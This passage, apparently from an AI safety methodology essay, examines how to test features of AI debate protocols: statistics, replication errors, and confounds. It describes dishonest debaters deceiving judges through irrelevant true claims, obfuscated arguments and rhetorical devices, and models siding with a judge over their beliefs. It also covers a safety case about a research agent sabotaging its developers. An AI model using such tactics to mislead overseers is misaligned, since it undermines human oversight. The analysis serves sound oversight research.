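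Researchers can handle pairing and clustering together by bootstrapping whole questions, as they can with Elo ratings. For this experiment, each redrawn question would include all three of its transcripts and the verdicts on them with and without queries. Researchers would calculate the difference in the dishonest win rate with and without queries for each redrawn set, then use those differences to form the interval. Elasky and colleagues use this method with 10,000 repetitions. The fact-check experimenter has published the transcripts and verdicts, so others could apply the method to the small judge's results.

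A paired comparison still needs a control for randomness in the judge. The settings in this experiment let a judge give different verdicts on the same transcript, so some verdicts that were right without queries and wrong with them might have changed anyway. Running the judge twice without queries would show how many verdicts change by chance.

### How many debates a comparison needs

Power is the probability that an experiment will detect an effect of a given size. For 80 per cent power at the .05 level, with separate questions for each protocol, the number of debates needed per protocol is approximately

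n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. To tell 76 per cent from 80 per cent, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.3424 ÷ 0.0016, or about 1,700 debates with each protocol. Telling 76 from 78 per cent would take about 6,900, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number.

Using the same questions for both protocols can considerably reduce the number of questions needed. If 8 per cent of all verdicts are right only under the better protocol and 4 per cent are right only under the other, about 590 questions are enough. The reduction is smaller if more verdicts change in both directions.

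By the unpaired formula, 318 independent debates would be enough to reliably detect a change of about nine points in the small judge's dishonest win rate. That rate rose by 2.8 points with one query and by 4.4 with five. Neither rise is significant, but the experiment was too small to conclude that queries made no difference.

Elasky and colleagues report this limit for the two pairings in which debate showed no benefit over consultancy. With almost 1,000 programming problems, they could reliably detect macro-F1 gains of at least about 3.3 points for gpt-oss and 4.6 for the smaller Qwen pairing. They conclude only that debate brought no gain larger than roughly three to five points. This is more useful than reporting "no effect", because readers can decide whether a gain of three points would matter.

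### A replication with 40 questions

Detecting large effects takes far fewer debates. In *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, Fleming reran Khan and colleagues' published code on 40 questions, using GPT-4 Turbo in every role and without selecting the most persuasive arguments. The run took about four hours and cost around $60.

| Protocol | Right verdicts | Accuracy | 95% interval |
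|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 16 of 40 | 40% | 26% to 55% |
| Consultancy, wrong answer | 13 of 40 | 32.5% | 20% to 48% |
| Consultancy, right answer | 39 of 40 | 97.5% | 87% to 99.6% |
| Debate | 33 of 40 | 82.5% | 68% to 91% |
| Debate with questions from the judge | 30 of 40 | 75% | 60% to 86% |
| Judge with the full story | 34 of 40 | 85% | 71% to 93% |

Fleming predicted that debate would beat direct answering by at least 20 percentage points. The observed lead is 42.5 points, with an interval from about 23 to 62, so 40 questions were enough to support the prediction. For debate with questions from the judge, the lead is 35 points, with an interval from about 15 to 55, so the benefit could be smaller than predicted.

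The comparison between the two kinds of debate is much weaker. Fleming notes that debate did better without questions from the judge, and suggests that questions may help only when the debaters are more strongly optimised. But the difference is three verdicts out of 40, and even if no other verdicts changed, a paired test would give a p-value of .25.

Debate's published 25-point lead over consultancy is partly due to an arithmetic error. The table gives average accuracy in consultancy as 57.5 per cent, but the 13 and 39 correct verdicts add up to 52 out of 80, or 65 per cent. The correction reduces debate's lead to 17.5 points, which is borderline significant if every verdict counts as independent.

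The expert judge was right on only one more question than the judge of the debates. Debate closed 17 questions of the 18-question gap between direct answering and the full story, a performance gap recovered of 94 per cent. One more right verdict would have raised that to 100 per cent, and two more would have put debate above its supposed ceiling. With so few questions, the figure can't show how close debate comes to the expert.

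### Testing many features at once

An experiment that makes many comparisons will probably produce some significant results by luck. In 40 independent tests of features that do nothing, the chance of at least one p-value below .05 is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87 per cent.

The fact-check experiment compares each judge's performance with one, two and five queries to its performance with none. For the small judge, treating every transcript as independent gives p-values of .37, .022 and .17. The two-query result stands out partly because it is the largest of the three effects. The Holm method allows for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, without letting a corrected value fall below the one before it. This raises the .022 to .067, which is no longer significant. All three comparisons also use the same no-query verdicts, so if those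 were unusually lucky, every number of queries would look harmful.

Carro and colleagues ran more than 40 experiments with model judges and used the Holm method throughout. They report that debate significantly improved GPT-5.2's accuracy, but that its fall in Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy was not significant. The changed verdicts put this contrast in a different light. The counts below come from the published percentages, and the uncorrected p-values from an exact paired test on those counts:

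| Judge and protocol | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | p before correction | p after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, debate | 2 | 13 | .007 | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 0 | 6 | .031 | .16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 17 | 5 | .017 | .068 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy | 22 | 7 | .008 | .041 |

With debate, GPT-5.2 gained 11 correct verdicts (p = .044) and Claude Sonnet 4 lost 12 (p = .068). The two changes are about the same size, so p-values on opposite sides of .05 don't show that debate helped GPT-5.2 and left Claude Sonnet 4 unaffected. The evidence that the two judges differ is stronger than the evidence for either change alone.

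The corrected p-values also depend on which tests the researchers group together. They made a separate group for each research question, and the published figures fit one group of five tests on Claude Sonnet 4 and another of eight on the other commercial models. If all 13 tests had been in one group, GPT-5.2's corrected p-value would have been about .08. Separate groups are a common and defensible choice, but GPT-5.2's result is fragile because it depends on that choice.

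Clustering weakens the result further. GPT-5.2's 198 verdicts come from about 100 pairs of statements, each judged with the arguments in both orders. Carro and colleagues treat these verdicts as independent because verdicts within the same broad topic were almost uncorrelated, but two verdicts on the same pair could still be correlated. If they always changed together, the result would rest on seven or eight changes instead of 15, and wouldn't be significant even before correction. For the small open models, the researchers used a test that keeps both orders together.

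Their main result with people is stronger. Of the 92 participants in the debate condition, 19 changed from the wrong answer to the right one and four changed from right to wrong. Each person judged only one debate. The p-value is about .003 before correction and .028 after.

The claim that this benefit carries over to related questions has much less support. The rise from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent is seven more right answers among 89 participants. The questions differed before and after the debate, so the researchers couldn't use a paired test and instead compared the final score with chance. That gives a p-value of about .14 before Holm correction and 1.0 after it. The corrected value isn't evidence that the benefit fails to carry over, because the Holm method caps p-values at 1.

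Carro and colleagues base the claim mainly on another comparison. Final accuracy was almost the same whether participants answered the debated question (57.6 per cent) or a related one (58.4 per cent), but the interval for the difference runs from −15 to +13 points. If nothing had carried over and accuracy on related questions had stayed at 50.6 per cent, the difference would have been 7 points, well inside that range. Showing that a true accuracy of 58.4 per cent is better than chance, with 80 per cent power, would take about 275 participants, three times as many as the condition had.

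## From a better score to the claim that a feature helps

Suppose an experimenter adds a feature to a debate protocol and judge accuracy rises from 76 to 80 per cent, in a sample large enough to rule out luck. To conclude that the feature helps the judge resist persuasive falsehood, the experimenter has to accept four premises:

1. Nothing that affects the judge changed except the feature.
2. The dishonest debater argued as well as it could and adapted to the feature.
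3. The judge and questions in the test can stand in for the ones that matter.
4. An average is good enough for the intended use.

Any of these can be false even when the rise in accuracy is real.

### Extra words and extra information

Many features give the judge more to read. Quotations add passages from a story the judge can't see, and queries add answers from a model that has the source. In the format used by Khan and colleagues, another round adds up to 300 words, 150 from each debater. A judge may benefit from the extra material without getting any better at resisting a lie.

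Khan and colleagues capped both debate and consultancy at 900 words, and the same cap could also help isolate the effect of extra rounds. An experimenter could compare three rounds of 150-word speeches with five rounds of 90-word speeches, since both total 900 words. Ninety words may be too few for a careful refutation, so the test could understate the benefit of extra rounds, but any gain couldn't be due to length.

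A word limit isn't enough for quotations, because 30 words from the story may tell the judge more than 100 words of argument. Separating the effects takes three versions of the debate, in which the judge reads only the arguments, only the quotations, or both. Two invented experiments show why:

| What the judge reads | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments only | 60% | 60% |
| Quotations only | 75% | 62% |
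| Both | 76% | 76% |

Adding quotations to the arguments raises the score by 16 points in both experiments. In experiment 1, the judge would have done almost as well with a bare list of passages, so the quotations help mainly by supplying missing text. In experiment 2, the judge needs the quotation to check the argument, but also needs the argument to understand why the quotation is relevant. Therefore, only experiment 2 suggests that quotations make arguments easier to test.

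The results of Arnesen and colleagues look more like experiment 1, because their judge did almost as well without any exchange between the two sides.

A feature may also use more computation, which could improve a score by itself. Elasky and colleagues checked this by running two independent consultants instead of one on the programming problems. Adding the second consultant didn't significantly improve the score for the larger Qwen pairing (+0.021 in macro-F1, p = .24) and lowered it for the smaller one (−0.056, p = .003). Extra advocacy therefore doesn't explain the improvement from adding a critic to the larger pairing.

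Adding a feature can also change the judge's instructions. In their 2026 training experiment, Kenton and colleagues told the baseline judge about Bob, an opponent who would win if Alice's answer was wrong, although Bob never appeared in the transcript. Without that line, debate might have had an advantage just because mentioning an opponent makes a judge more suspicious.

### Debaters that won't lie

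As Khan and colleagues found, a model told to defend a false answer may simply concede. Let k be the share of debates in which the dishonest debater concedes, and a the judge's accuracy in the rest. If the judge is always right after a concession, then

accuracy = k + (1 − k) × a

Concessions always make accuracy look better than it would be against a determined liar. Their effect on the measured benefit of a feature can go either way:

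- **Too large.** The judge is right in 70 per cent of contested debates, with or without the feature. But instructions that mention fact-checking make the debater concede 40 per cent of the time instead of 20. Accuracy rises from 76 to 82 per cent, although the judge is no better at spotting lies.
- **Too small.** The debater concedes 40 per cent of the time in both versions, and the feature raises accuracy in contested debates from 70 to 80 per cent. Overall accuracy rises only from 82 to 88 per cent.

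Experimenters can count the concessions and also report accuracy on the debates without them. Those debates won't be a random sample, though, because a model may be more likely to defend a falsehood it finds plausible.

A model can also undermine the test without conceding. In their 2026 experiment, Carro and colleagues worried that models trained to be truthful would move towards a shared position and express the same content in different words. They therefore required each debater to keep to one general line of argument. This kept the two positions distinct, but it also stopped the dishonest debater from switching to a more persuasive falsehood.

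### Debaters that believe what they say

Debate is supposed to make lying difficult, but a debater that believes a wrong answer isn't lying and may defend it as well as its opponent defends the truth. In Carro and colleagues' 2025 study of subjective questions, all four models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed, in both debate and consultancy.

Before some debates, however, the researchers described a judge who would probably disagree with the model, then let the model choose a side. For a model that put duty above retribution, for example, the judge was vindictive and favoured vigilante justice. The models tended to choose the side that suited the judge over the one that matched their beliefs, so their reluctance to argue against a belief may fade when winning depends on doing so.

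A capable model usually believes the correct answer to a factual question, which helps the honest side, but its belief helps the dishonest side when it is mistaken. Suppose that in self-play the honest side wins 85 per cent of debates when the model believes the correct answer and 55 per cent when it believes the wrong one. With the same debaters, judge and rules, judge accuracy is 82 per cent if the model is right on 90 per cent of the questions and 73 per cent if it is right on 60 per cent.

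A test on questions the debaters know well will therefore make the protocol look better than it is, and supervisors need the most help on questions the debaters don't know well. Experimenters can ask the debater each question directly before the debate and report separate results for the ones it gets wrong. The size of the difference is uncertain, because the 2025 questions had no correct answers and the judge's own opinions may explain part of the advantage debaters seemed to have when arguing for what they believed.

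### Debaters that adapt

A debater willing to lie may still lose because it hasn't learned to get around the feature. In the fact-check experiment, the small judge often trusted the dishonest debater after a query confirmed a claim that was true but irrelevant. A debater that expected queries could fill its speeches with such claims, and one that expected its quotations to be checked could quote accurately but leave out the context.

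Best-of-N sampling is a simple way to test whether a feature still helps once debaters adapt to it. The experimenter samples N candidate arguments, keeps the one that works best on a judge who has the feature, and measures the feature's benefit at several values of N. If the feature adds four points when N is 1, two when N is 4 and nothing when N is 16, it helped only against debaters that hadn't adapted.

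More rounds also give a losing debater more chances to confuse the judge. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), a theoretical paper, points out that the losing side might complicate the debate to make the outcome less predictable. If a judge is right 80 per cent of the time when the debate is clear and 50 per cent when it is too tangled to follow, the dishonest debater can raise its chance of winning from 20 to 50 per cent by tangling the debate, without making a good argument.

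*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) measured how far rhetoric can move human judges. The researchers used four detective stories with known culprits. In each six-turn debate, one model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The researchers then had a model rewrite one side's arguments using one of four devices: anchoring the judge on early information, logical fallacies, professional jargon or greater length. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate, either original or rewritten.

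On average, the devices moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the side that used them, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The 8.6-point average is half the difference between giving a device to one side and giving it to the other. Moving a device from the honest to the dishonest side would therefore lower accuracy by about 17 points, which could easily cancel the benefit of a feature that raises accuracy by four points.

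The researchers kept a rewritten debate only if the device swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way. The 8.6 points therefore apply to devices that had already swayed an AI judge, which is a reasonable model of a debater that practises on AI judges before it faces people. The statistical model has no term for the story or the transcript, and there were only four stories, so the interval probably understates the uncertainty.

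Greater length had the largest estimated effect, about 11 points, but the longer speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, so the effect may not be due to length alone. None of the four devices had a significant effect when analysed alone.

### Other judges and other questions

A feature helps by removing a particular obstacle, and the obstacle varies with the judge and the question. Kenton and colleagues (2024) read 24 debates that their strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had got wrong. Twelve came from ProntoQA, a set of logic problems. In 11 of these, the judge itself made a logical error, often after the honest debater had identified the flaw in the other side's case. A feature that encourages debaters to find more flaws would do little for this judge, but it might help one that reasons better.

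The other 12 debates came from TruthfulQA and went wrong for different reasons. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose a reading that suited its answer. In two, the honest debater argued badly, and in two more, the judge overlooked part of the question. In one, the judge made a logical error, and in the last, settling the question required outside information. Clearer questions would have prevented half of these mistakes and are more likely to help than any change to the rules of debate.

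Judges may also need time to learn how to use a feature. Michael and colleagues let their judges and debaters develop shared norms, including a strong norm against lying. Judges sometimes forgave an exposed lie because the debaters were fallible, but the researchers expect punishing lies to become more useful as debaters improve. A test with inexperienced judges could miss that benefit.

Experimenters choose questions with known answers so they can score the verdicts. Kenton and colleagues hope to use debate for fuzzier tasks, such as deciding whether code is easy to maintain, but their 2026 experiment used mathematics. Their 2024 study showed that a gain on questions with a hidden text may not carry over to questions without one.

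Questions with known answers may also leave out a kind of falsehood that debate handles badly. An obfuscated argument breaks a false claim into many steps, one of which is wrong, but neither debater can tell which. An opponent who guesses among 20 steps has a 5 per cent chance of finding the error. Checking quotations wouldn't help, since every quotation could be accurate. A feature that does well on short questions about stories might fail on the long technical arguments where people would most want to use debate.

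### Average accuracy and the worst case

A higher average score may be enough for someone who wants help with everyday questions, but not for a safety argument, because a dishonest system might concentrate its efforts where the judge is weakest.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what such an argument would require. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. It makes four claims:

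1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best strategies.
2. With those strategies, the system gives wrong answers in only a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps that share below a limit, ε.
4. Errors at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

Buhl and her co-authors can't tell which errors will escape the judge, so they assume that each one does as much harm as possible. They then ask how many bad actions it would take to sabotage the research. Suppose it takes 10, and the agent performs 500 actions before the developers reset it. If errors are independent, the chance of 10 or more is about 3 per cent when the trained system's error rate, ε, is 1 per cent, and 54 per cent when ε is 2 per cent. A small difference in ε can therefore greatly change the risk of sabotage, and judge accuracy doesn't measure ε.

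The kind of judging error also matters. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out during training, but not systematic ones, such as a weakness for emotional appeals. The same distinction applies to their plan for checking the agent's final research paper, in which a checker debates the paper several times and the company uses it only if every debate ends in the paper's favour.

Suppose two judges each miss a serious flaw in 20 per cent of debates, so a single round of testing would give them the same score. The first judge's misses are random, so a flawed paper has only a 0.03 per cent chance of passing five debates. The second judge always misses the same fifth of flaws, so the chance stays at 20 per cent however often the debate is repeated.

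Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) show that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win, argue that a protocol has to withstand the worst claim an adversary could reach, and suggest that diverse juries may help. Carro and colleagues describe their own results as average-case, because their debaters argued fixed statements and couldn't choose claims that a judge tends to get wrong. After conferring, their panels of seven copies of one model fell from 50.9 to 48.1 per cent accuracy, which was not a significant change, while panels of different models improved.

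An invented example shows how a feature could raise the average and make the worst case worse:

| Type of question | Share of test | Accuracy without feature | Accuracy with feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 82% | 89% |
| Judge has a blind spot | 5% | 50% | 10% |
| All questions | 100% | 80% | 85% |

A debater that can steer the argument towards the blind spot now wins 90 per cent of the time there, up from 50 per cent. Experimenters can look for such cases by reporting accuracy for each type of question, and by paying people or training models to find questions on which the feature fails. Random testing is a poor substitute, because even 300 debates without an error show only that the error rate is probably below about 1 per cent on questions chosen in the same way.

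In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) wants protocols that stay safe when the people answering questions are sometimes systematically wrong. Wei Dai, commenting on the post, asked how experiments could verify the assumed error rate when many relevant questions have no known answer. Buhl and colleagues suggest comparing people's judgements with the truth in fields such as mathematics, but accept that the results may not carry over. They also say it is hard to know how low systematic error would need to be, and consider their safety case weak with current techniques.

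### When "no difference" means a feature is useless

The same premises apply when a feature appears to do nothing. Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals from their debates, so the judge saw only the solution and the opening positions. For the larger Qwen pairing on code, macro-F1 was 0.833 with rebuttals and 0.846 without. Scores were higher with rebuttals in four of the eight pairings and lower in the other four. The largest difference was a loss of 0.050 for the smaller Qwen pairing on mathematics.

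To call rebuttals useless, the researchers would have to rule out a gain large enough to matter. In the three pairings that benefited from debate, the judge gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals at least 94 per cent of the time. At most 59 verdicts therefore changed on the 976 programming problems, so the margin of error on the change in accuracy is about 1.5 points either way. If rebuttals are worth including only for a gain of at least three points, a result near zero is good evidence against including them. On the 120 puzzles, the margin could be over four points, so a useful gain is still possible.

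The debates also have to contain false objections for rebuttals to correct. In this protocol the critic rarely objected to a correct solution, so the proposer had few to answer. A dishonest critic that had to attack every solution would raise more false objections.

Finally, the prospect of a rebuttal may deter lying. In the primes example, Alice gives true counts because Bob would expose a false one. Once both have learned this, Bob has nothing to object to, and deleting his turn from the finished transcripts wouldn't change any verdicts. But if Alice knew that Bob would never get a turn, she could safely lie. Removing rebuttals from debates between prompted models can't measure this effect, because those models haven't learned from being caught.

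In the training experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the solver's reply helped only when the judge was weakened, which gives some reason to take the possibility seriously. Elasky and colleagues limit their conclusion to labelling answers without training. For that purpose, a single critique is probably enough and takes less work than a full debate. Their result is not a reason to remove rebuttals from a training protocol.

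### Matching the measure to the claim

The opening section distinguished three claims about resisting falsehood. The table restates each one for a single feature.

| Claim | Measure | Comparison needed | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge is right more often with the feature | Judge accuracy, with separate error rates for right and wrong answers | The same judge and questions without the feature, with equal length and information; also direct answering | No gain large enough to matter, or the same gain from the extra material alone |
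| With the feature, arguing for the truth is the better strategy | The honest side's win rate in self-play, or the correct-answer advantage, for each type of question | Equally skilled debaters on both sides, with a dishonest debater that is willing to lie and has adapted to the feature | The dishonest side wins at least half the time, overall or on a type of question that debaters can recognise |
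| Both remain true as debaters grow stronger or train to win | The change in accuracy and in the honest side's win rate as debater strength rises | Several strengths of one model, including copies trained with the feature, before the same judge | The feature's benefit disappears, or the honest side's win rate falls to half or below |
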